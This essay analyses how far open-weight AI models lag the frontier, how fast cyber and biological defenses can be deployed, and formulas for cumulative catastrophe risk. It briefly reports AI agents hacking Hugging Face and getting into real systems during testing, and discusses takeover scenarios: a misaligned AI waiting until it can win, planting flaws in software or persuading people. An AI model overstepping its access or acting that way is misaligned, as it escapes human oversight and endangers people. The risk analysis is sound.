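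The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well on 70 short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

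*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, based on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
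|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
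| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General index | 2 months at release |

Some of this variation comes from when people measure the lag. An open model is closest to the frontier on the day of its release, and its lag then grows by one day each day until a better open model replaces it. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If every release trails the frontier by two months and a new one appears every six months, the lag ranges from two to eight months and averages five.

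### Why benchmarks can mislead

Open-weight models seem to do better on public tests than on tests their developers haven't seen, so estimates of how far they lag the frontier are probably too short when based on public benchmarks. V4 Pro was two months behind the frontier by DeepSeek's own figures and eight months behind by CAISI's. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, V4 Pro solved 74% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On a private test that CAISI built, which involves rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 60%. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.7 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the same private test.

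The choice of tests can matter even more, as results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed in July 2026. Only the two newest American models ranked above it on Artificial Analysis's ranking. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability, found it far below the frontier. Given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never built an attack that could run arbitrary code on the target. The best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

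But K3 also finished the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, about three months earlier, in April. The best closed models finish it in six or seven of ten attempts, and the simulated network has no active defenders. Still, an attacker who can retry may need only one success, so for that attacker the date when an open model first succeeds matters more than the date when its average catches up with closed models.

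All these comparisons also start from public releases, while the gap starts when someone can build the system. If a company finishes a dangerous model four months before releasing it, and an open model matches it six months after the release, the measured lag is six months but the proliferation lag is ten. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which would shorten the lag between developers but not the time until anyone can download an equivalent model.

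Other problems make the lag look longer than it is. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. Outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which lowers their scores. CAISI avoided this by running the models itself and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' own results.

For misuse, the practical lag may be shorter than any figure in the table. CAISI ran its hacking tests on American models with some of their safeguards turned off, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so a weaker open model may already be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed one. The open model can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.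 The DeepSeek model doesn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

### How the measurements compare with AI 2027

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the other companies are three to nine months behind the leader. The measured lags nearly match this range, but they aren't quite comparable, because the scenario compares companies' best systems, including private ones, and many of the leader's rivals are American companies that don't release their weights.

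Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check of *AI 2027*'s assumptions about the gaps between companies. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as a Google model from eight weeks earlier, and Meta's Muse Spark scored about the same as an Anthropic model from nine weeks earlier. The differences between these scores are smaller than their uncertainty, so the order of the companies is unclear. But the leading American companies seem to be closer together than *AI 2027* assumed, while the lag of Chinese companies fits its range fairly well.

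A lead of a few months would also matter more during takeoff. A rival following the same path six months later would stay six months behind, but the leader would make far more progress in those six months than it would today. If takeoff lasts thirteen months, the median in the *AI 2027* forecast, this rival would start takeoff when the leader was almost halfway through it. The rival might never finish, because the leader could use a superintelligence to stop it.

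### How falling costs widen access

The lags above are for companies that can spend heavily on training. As training gets cheaper, universities, small companies and poorer governments can join them. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that each year a developer needs about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability. MIRI's researchers used a slower rate of threefold. The difference changes the time by more than half:

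| Cost of a training run that costs $1 billion today | Years at sixfold a year | Years at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| $10 million | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| $1 million | 3.9 | 6.3 |

Cheaper chips would shorten all of these times. If the gap lasts a few months, only big companies and governments are likely to build the dangerous system, but over a decade thousands of organizations might be able to build it.

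Compute requirements may fall even faster for followers, who can learn from the leader. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10^25 operations to train V4 Pro, roughly a seventh of its estimate for GPT-5. If CAISI is right that the two models are similarly capable, the compute requirement fell about sevenfold in under nine months. At a rate of sixfold a year, it would have fallen three- to fourfold. This compares only one pair of models, and Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative.

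Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave a reason to distrust such figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years.

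If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, limits on the size of training runs won't hold followers back for long. A run within MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations could match today's 10^26-operation runs in 2.6 years.

But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A small laboratory can copy a published method cheaply, but it can't afford the thousands of experiments that produced the method. Falling costs therefore increase the number of followers much faster than the number of leaders. How soon the followers catch up depends partly on how well the leaders keep secrets.

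People can use a dangerous model without training one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A criminal with a gaming computer may therefore be a year or less behind one who can rent a data center.

### What could lengthen the lag

Chinese companies have been able to rent advanced American chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license for such chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

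In the simple example where each release trails by two months, increasing the time between releases from six months to twelve would raise the average lag from five months to eight, and the longest from eight to fourteen. Other developers would release some models in the meantime, but with less compute, each new model would probably start further behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag of Chinese models at up to nine months, only slightly worse than CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

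American companies are also trying to stop *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with the chip rules, are delaying releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Cutting off distillation could slow Chinese companies for years if they have relied on it heavily, but they will find other data if they have mostly used it as a shortcut.

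Holding back a frontier model prevents distillation, since nobody outside the company can collect its outputs. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This could lengthen the real lag between closed and open models, but the measured lag could shrink because it would leave out unreleased models.

China also proposed export controls in October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but it exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Chinese companies could probably keep releasing weights under these rules, unless officials used licensing to stop them.

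Measures like these might add months to the lag, and possibly a year or more if several work together. The extra time could matter a lot if alignment takes a year or two, but much less if it takes a decade. The measures also do nothing about released model weights, because nobody can take those back.

### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They treat inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products as separate steps, and argue that adoption can't go faster than people and organizations change. For example, factory owners gained little from electricity for about forty years because they first had to redesign their factories around it.

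Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators want more evidence before they rely on the next tool.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates a similar delay, which he calls the *diffusion gap* and defines as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does at least half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it is under 3 years and a 50% chance that it is under 10. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way. An AI that can do office work could also install itself and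 train the staff, so a company wouldn't need to hire specialists first. Alexander expects regulation to be the main cause of a longer delay, though he notes that it has held up even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's larger disagreement with Alexander is about how far AI will advance in the meantime. They doubt that it will far outpace people's ability to control it. Alexander's median estimate is four years between AI that can do most office jobs and AI that is smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields. If both of his medians are right, superhuman AI will arrive while most offices are still adopting the AI that can do their jobs.

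### Danger inside the developer's own data center

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI would have to prove itself reliable in less critical work before anyone let it make consequential decisions. This would protect well against systems that fail in obvious ways, or that are dangerous only if people put them in charge of something. It would work less well against an AI that behaves only until it has enough power.

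It also doesn't cover the developer, which can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready. Nobody had to adopt AI for OpenAI's agents to hack Hugging Face or for Claude models to get into real computer systems during testing, because the targets were ordinary computers on the internet.

Slow adoption would still make a takeover harder. An AI in a data center needs electricity, chips and eventually some way to act in the physical world. If people still run the power stations and factories, the AI has to deceive, persuade or pay them, and they might notice. But this protection weakens as the AI becomes more capable. Alexander thinks the easiest way for an AI to become unstoppable is superhuman persuasion, which might come before wide adoption.

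Slow adoption could also prevent the small disasters that would warn people of a large one. Alexander gives a 50% chance that an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as September 11 did before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. One reason he doesn't go higher is that companies may keep AI away from important systems until it is superintelligent, and a superintelligent AI would know not to attack too early.

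Slow adoption can be a serious disadvantage when a technology can be used as a weapon. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital or a water company may need years to approve one. The months between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability are known as the *adaptation buffer*. If attackers adopt AI faster than defenders do, this buffer may run out before most defenders have started using AI.

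## How long defenses take in cybersecurity and biology

A buffer of a few months helps only if defenders can finish useful defenses in that time. If they can, the gap may close without anyone solving alignment, because a society with secure computers and good protection against disease could withstand criminals who use AI, and perhaps some misaligned AIs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends this kind of preparation because controlling who has AI gets harder as the number of developers grows.

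Patching most software takes weeks to months, about as long as recent buffers have lasted. Vaccinating the world or cleaning the air in most buildings takes years.

### The condition that buffers imply

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments should use adaptation buffers to build defenses. She doesn't think they can keep a dangerous capability scarce forever, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She estimates that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

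Her proposal implies that defenses must be ready before the capability is widely available. Defenders can start when they see the capability coming, so good forecasts give them extra time:

time without protection = time to build the defense − warning before the capability appears − proliferation lag

Suppose a defense takes 24 months to build, the warning comes three months before the first dangerous model, and other people get an equivalent model six months after the first. The gap between the first dangerous model and the defense lasts 21 months. Only the leading developer has such a model for the first six months, and anyone can use one for the remaining 15.

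Toner would lengthen the buffer by starting it earlier, through better forecasts, and ending it later, through modest delays to wide release. She thought society had already entered the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported in early 2025 that its models were close to providing such help. If her figure of a couple of years applies here, this buffer ends in about early 2027.

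She acknowledges that the strategy could fail. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is also pessimistic about how society would cope if several such threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

### From a weak test network to a hardened one

AISI's simulated company networks, which models have to take over without human help, provide the best-dated evidence of how fast the threat to computer networks has grown. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ones with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). By December, two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest, Zero Energy, which has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

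| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| AISI reported the first success | April 2026 | December 1, 2026 |
| Results | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: all 11 completed runs |
| People defending the network | None | None |
| Automated security software | None | Yes |
| Unintended help | None reported | A setup error gave the models extra starting access |

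AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the attack on the first network, compared with 16 for the next-best model. It failed on a second network, which simulated an industrial control system, but a newer version of Mythos succeeded there in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a test network called Zero Energy. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it from November 10 to 13, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive said it had expected the network to hold for much longer.

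These tests don't show that AI can break into any company in a day. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several reasons for caution. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. AISI had switched off one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons, and had disabled the safeguards in the models' public versions. The setup error also let the models skip a stage of the attack that AISI meant them to complete.

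But GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never solved Zero Energy, while the two newer models solved it in every run they finished, and that difference is hard to explain away. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April. Models went from three successes in ten on an easy network to success in every completed run on a hard one in less time than many companies need to approve a new security product.

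### Whether patches arrive in time

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Defenders would have had until about November 2026 before other developers caught up, if those developers had stayed on that trend. This lead is inferred from the trend, and the lead on the test network was much shorter. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The open-weight Kimi K3 followed in July with a single success.

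The buffer for this capability therefore lasted between three and seven months, depending on whether one successful attempt by an open model is enough to end it. Anthropic tried to use that time by giving defenders access first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes Project Glasswing, in which large technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organizations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code. Anthropic provided $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

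Finding flaws seems to have gone well. In November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

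Installing the fixes is slower. Organizations should be quickest to fix flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organizations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of these flaws, and about 8% were still open after a year. Attackers typically began scanning the internet for such flaws within five days.

Suppose that defenders with early access to a model need two months to find a flaw and write a patch. At the speed Verizon measured, organizations would have fixed half of the affected systems almost four months after defenders got access, but about 8% would still be unpatched after fourteen months. A buffer of three to seven months is long enough to protect many organizations but far too short to protect all. Doubling the buffer would help most of the slower organizations a lot, though it would hardly help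 the slowest few.

AI can speed up the first part of this process by finding flaws and writing and testing patches. It helps less when a hospital has to schedule downtime or a factory's machines run on unsupported software. After AISI's December results, the NCSC advised organizations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Going from 55 days to a few hours would require making updates automatic almost everywhere and replacing the equipment that can't receive them.

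In September, attacks had not increased on a scale comparable to the record number of patches. By late November, the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers used cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. This suggests that the slowest organizations are already in trouble, even though the tools gave attackers no new abilities. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, which would give its operators until about late 2028 to prepare.

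### How long biological defenses take

Nobody has run a test like AISI's for a society under biological attack, so the best evidence comes from natural outbreaks. Responding to an outbreak takes several steps, and AI would help much more with some than with others.

| Step | Past or target time | What limits it | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an outbreak | About 4 weeks for COVID-19, 3 months for Ebola in 2014; the target is 7 days | Collecting samples and reporting cases | Spotting unfamiliar genetic sequences |
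| Designing a vaccine | 2 days for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | Very little | Designs for less familiar pathogens |
| Testing and authorizing it | Most of the 326 days from genetic sequence to first authorization | Immune responses and infections among volunteers | Planning trials and analyzing results |
| Vaccinating half the world | About 13 months more | Factories, transport and clinics | Production planning |
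| Supplying masks | Days from a stockpile, months without one | Factories | Very little in an emergency |
| Cleaning the air in most buildings | Years | Equipment and installers | Product design |

The 326 days run from January 11, 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, to December 2, when Britain authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine. This was already an emergency effort, with governments paying for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. If it succeeded and distribution took as long as before, the time from sequence to vaccinating half the world would fall only from about 24 months to 16.

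An AI that designs a perfect vaccine in a minute would shorten this timeline by two days. It might save more time by making some trials unnecessary, for example if regulators accepted its predictions of which vaccines are safe. But regulators would probably want years of evidence that the predictions are right, which is another reason to start before an emergency.

Even 100 days is too long to wait for a vaccine if an outbreak grows unchecked. If cases double every three days, one case becomes about a million in 60 days. If masks and cleaner air lengthen the doubling time to 30 days, cases grow only about tenfold in 100 days. Defenses that are already in place therefore need to slow the spread while researchers develop a vaccine.

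Air cleaning in most buildings is the slowest of these to install. The European Commission estimated in 2020 that about 11% of the European Union's buildings undergo some renovation each year. If owners installed air cleaning only during renovations, reaching every building would take about nine years. Plug-in filters and germ-killing lamps would be much faster to install because they need little construction, but someone would still have to make hundreds of millions of them and persuade people to leave them on.

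Making and spreading a pathogen takes materials and laboratory work as well as knowledge. These physical limits, which have no equivalent in hacking, also lengthen the buffer in biology. Toner suggests lengthening it further by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### Buterin's case for defense

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) thinks the *AI 2027* scenario makes defense look weaker than it would be, especially against the biological attack in its race ending. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely change, even though medicine in the same scenario cures cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

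He roughly estimates that better air might reduce disease transmission fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected might reduce it threefold, and stronger immune defenses might reduce it by another factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, within his estimate of 10 to 20. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that number below one and the outbreak would die out. A tenfold reduction would leave it at 1.5, and the disease would still spread.

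The result also depends on how many buildings have the equipment. If half of transmission happens in buildings without cleaner air, the fourfold reduction becomes only 1.6-fold, and the total reduction falls from 18-fold to about sevenfold. That would still stop a disease like the original strain of COVID-19, which spread to about three people per case, but not one like measles. Buterin's defenses would be valuable long before they were complete, although stopping the most contagious pathogens would require nearly full coverage.

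In cybersecurity, he expects attackers to benefit first and defenders to win eventually. A superhuman bug finder is very dangerous if only attackers have it. Once everyone has one, developers can run it on their own code before release, leaving attackers little to exploit. The record number of patches in 2026 fits this prediction, but it doesn't show how many flaws remain.

His third concern is that a superhumanly persuasive AI could talk people out of defending themselves. He proposes giving people AIs that run on their own devices and warn them about manipulation. Getting these to everyone would take a long time, but he thinks it might be enough for politicians, officials and programmers to have them.

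Buterin argues that a substantial chance of losing such a war might deter an AI from starting it, particularly one that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose. He doesn't claim that people would win comfortably. His defenses can work only if the leading AI doesn't control local security forces everywhere, can't hack every defense at once, and doesn't control information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. He calls his arguments speculative and would still slow superintelligence down, because he thinks it would be less risky in ten years than in three.

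### Whether defenders can keep up

The usual reply is that defenders adopt new technology more slowly than attackers. Casey Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, blames slow committees and old equipment, such as an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software depends on it. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC said in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, so automated defenses would struggle to keep pace.

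Buterin accepts that many of his measures look unrealistic today, but says *AI 2027* is set in a different world. This is a good answer to the scenario's claim that everyone would certainly die. It is less reassuring about the first year or two after a dangerous capability appears, when attackers have the new technology and most hospitals still have the old one. Fast AI progress makes this worse because it brings new attacks sooner without speeding up committee decisions.

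Defenders also have to cover every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. If a company has 1,000 systems and each has a 99.9% chance of being secure, the chance that all of them are secure is only 37%. Raising the figure for each system to 99.99% raises the overall chance to 90%, so small improvements to each system matter a great deal.

This disadvantage partly reverses once an attacker is inside. If a takeover requires 20 steps and each carries a 5% chance of alerting someone, the attacker has a 36% chance of finishing unnoticed. AISI's tests left out this defensive advantage because nobody was there to respond. A version of Zero Energy with a good security team using its own AI would be a much better test of Buterin's claim.

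Toner and Buterin also disagree about how far ahead the leader should be. Toner wants a somewhat longer lag before dangerous models spread, to give defenders time. Buterin worries that if one AI gets far ahead, nobody else will have the technology to resist it, so he wants others to keep up. Toner's approach seems better if the main danger is criminals, but a longer lag could leave everyone else defenseless if the danger is the leading AI itself. Early access for defenders, as in Project Glasswing, is a partial compromise, but the leading developer can withdraw it.

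### Which defenses would work against a superintelligence

Toner says her argument for buffers doesn't cover AI takeover, because people have no experience of adapting to machines smarter than they are. Many of the best defenses against human misuse work by keeping a person from getting knowledge, materials or access, and a misaligned superintelligence might need no help with any of these. Defenses that work whoever is attacking are more promising:

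| Defense | Against human misuse | Against a misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on public models | Useful until people can download an equivalent model | Almost useless, since it isn't a customer |
| Screening DNA orders | Useful | Weak, since it could deceive suppliers or control a laboratory |
| Vaccines for known pathogens | Useful | Weak, since it could design a different one |
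| Masks and air cleaning | Useful | Some use, but only against airborne attacks |
| Secure software | Useful | Potentially very useful, if people can trust whoever wrote and checked it |
| Manual controls for power and water | Useful for recovery | Some use, because it would have to deal with the people operating them |

Secure software is probably the most valuable of these defenses. It could keep an AI inside its data center and stop it from disabling the other defenses, which is one of Buterin's preconditions. But companies will increasingly use AI to write and check that software, and a misaligned AI could leave flaws for itself to exploit. This defense therefore depends partly on AIs that people can trust, or on mathematical proofs that people can check without trusting an AI.

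Defenders also have less time against a misaligned AI than against human misuse. The danger from misuse grows as a capability spreads, so the proliferation lag gives defenders extra months. A misaligned AI is dangerous from the first system, which leaves only the warning time before that system arrives. In the earlier example, the defense that takes 24 months and starts three months before the first dangerous model would leave people exposed for 21 months instead of 15. At the pace of ordinary renovation, air cleaning would have to start about nine years before the AI arrived.

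## How cumulative risk changes with the length of the gap

In the last example, a late defense left people exposed to a misaligned AI for 21 months, compared with 15 months for ordinary misuse. The extra six months raise the *cumulative risk*, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point during the gap. How much they raise it depends on the *hazard rate*, the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the cumulative risk is about 6% over 15 months and about 8% over 21 months. At 50% a year, the risks are 46% and 58%.

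### The basic formula

Suppose that five actors, which could be companies or governments, can build a dangerous system, and that each has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that all five get through a year safely is 0.99^5, or about 95%. The chance that they get through ten years is 0.99^50, which makes the cumulative risk 39.5%. A catastrophe could happen on any day, and treating the danger as continuous gives a simpler formula:

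P = 1 − exp(−*hNT*)

Here *h* is the hazard rate per actor per year, *N* is the number of actors, *T* is the length of the gap in years, and exp(*x*) means e^*x*. With a hazard rate of 1% and five actors, the risk is 2.5% for a gap of six months, 14% for three years and 39% for ten. These lengths roughly match, in order, the gap in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, the shortest gap implied by Amodei's 2025 dates, and the gap in *AI 2040*.

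All the inputs are illustrative, and some researchers would use a much higher hazard rate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an AI Futures Project example in which takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, the same figure Greenblatt gives for Plan E. The five illustrative actors would take almost 28 years to reach the same risk. The AI Futures Project has also suggested capping each company's existential risk per month, for example at 1%. If five companies all ran at that limit, the cumulative risk would reach 26% in six months and 83% in three years.

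The formula depends only on the sum of the actors' hazard rates, so one reckless actor can account for most of the risk. Suppose four careful actors each have a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and a fifth has a rate of 4.6%. The sum is still 5% a year. If the four careful actors became perfectly safe, the risk over three years would fall only from 14% to 13%.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes the assumptions one at a time, then combines the last two changes.

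| Assumption | 6 months | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five actors at 1% a year each | 2.5% | 14% | 39% |
| Ten actors instead of five | 4.9% | 26% | 63% |
| 10% a year each instead of 1% | 22% | 78% | 99% |
| Number of actors doubles every year | 2.9% | 40% | Almost 100% |
| Hazard rate halves every year | 2.1% | 6% | 7% |
| Actors double and hazard rate halves | 2.5% | 14% | 39% |

If the number of actors doubles every year, there are forty after three years and more than 5,000 after ten. If each actor's hazard rate halves every year instead, each year adds half as much risk as the one before, and the total risk never exceeds about 7%. If both happen, the combined hazard rate stays constant.

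For a gap of a few months, the starting hazard rate matters most, because the trends have little time to take effect. Raising that rate tenfold increases the six-month risk from 2.5% to 22%, while doubling the number of actors every year increases the risk only to 2.9%. Over several years, the risk depends most on whether each actor becomes safer faster than the number of actors grows.

Small differences in these trends can greatly change the cumulative risk. If the number of actors grows by 50% a year and each one's hazard rate falls by 40% a year, the risk is 27% after ten years and never exceeds 38%. If the hazard rate falls by only 30% a year, the ten-year risk is 48%, and a catastrophe becomes certain if the gap never closes.

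Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard rate, so any figure for the reduction is an assumption. In an example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research reduces the hazard of every later model to about 36% of what it would have been. At that rate, the total risk for the five actors would never exceed about 5%.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much a proliferation lag reduces risk. If four of the actors get the dangerous system six months after the first, the risk over a six-month gap falls from 2.5% to 0.5%, but the risk over a ten-year gap falls only from 39% to 38%.

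### Shared flaws and unknown difficulty

The formula assumes that the actors' risks are independent, but AI companies use similar training methods and often learn from each other. If one company's approach to alignment fails badly, the others' probably will too. In an extreme case, if there were a 20% chance that everyone's present methods fail badly and no danger otherwise, the cumulative risk could not exceed 20%, however long the gap lasted.

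To compare this with the basic formula, suppose that each of the five actors has a hazard rate of 5% a year if the methods are bad and zero if they are good. The average is still 1%:

| | 6 months | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 2.5% | 14% | 39% |
| 20% chance that everyone's methods are bad | 2.4% | 11% | 18% |

Sharing the flaw makes almost no difference over six months but more than halves the ten-year risk. It also makes the number of actors less important. Going from five actors to ten raises the ten-year risk from 18% to 20% when they share the flaw, and from 39% to 63% when the risks are independent.

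If each of the five companies instead had an independent 20% chance of bad methods, there would be a 67% chance that at least one had them.

A shared flaw also makes shortening the gap less valuable. Cutting the gap from ten years to six lowers the risk from 39% to 26% if the risks are independent, but only from 18% to 16% in the example with a shared flaw. In that example, testing whether the methods work is much more valuable. If researchers could find out at the start that the methods don't work, and everyone would then stop, all of the risk could be removed.

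Every year without a catastrophe is also some evidence that the methods are good. In the example, the chance that they are bad falls from 20% to about 11% after three safe years and 2% after ten. But this calculation assumes that bad methods are equally likely to cause a catastrophe in any year. If a misaligned AI waits until it is strong enough to win, safe years are much weaker evidence.

### How the process can end early

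A takeover can happen only once, so ten years at 5% a year give a risk of 39% rather than 50%. The basic formula already accounts for this, but it leaves out the possibility that someone builds a safe system first and uses it to stop everyone else from building dangerous ones.

If there is a 10% chance each year of a safe ending, the five actors' ten-year risk falls from 39% to 26%. The risk can't exceed one-third however long the gap lasts, because a safe ending is twice as likely each year as a catastrophe. Over six months, the chance of a safe ending barely changes the risk.

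More actors might also mean more chances of a safe ending. If each actor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 2% chance of ending the danger each year, the eventual risk is one-third whether there are two actors or twenty, though with twenty the outcome comes sooner. The eventual risk then depends far more on the ratio of the two chances than on the number of actors.

This could easily be too optimistic. To build such a system, a developer needs something close to robust alignment, which by definition nobody has during the gap, so an early safe ending would depend on luck. The developer would also need the power and the will to stop its competitors. In *AI 2027*, even the aligned superintelligence only reaches a settlement with its misaligned rival.

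### Why delay can both lower and raise the risk

Risk rises the longer someone can build a dangerous AI system but no one can align it. More time before such a system exists can lower the risk, because researchers may finish more of the alignment work first. This earlier period is usually what people mean when they ask for more time.

The effect of a pause depends on when it happens and on what alignment researchers do during it. The following table uses an earlier example in which a dangerous system is five years away and alignment is nine years away. The risk comes from five actors, at 1% a year each.

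| What happens | Dangerous system | Alignment | Gap | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 5 years away | 9 years away | 4 years | 18% |
| Two-year pause, alignment research continues normally | 7 | 9 | 2 years | 10% |
| Two-year pause, alignment research at half speed | 7 | 10 | 3 years | 14% |
| Two-year pause, alignment research stops too | 7 | 11 | 4 years | 18% |
| No pause, but alignment takes two years longer | 5 | 11 | 6 years | 26% |

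A pause before the danger starts therefore lowers the risk only if alignment research continues, even without more advanced models to study.

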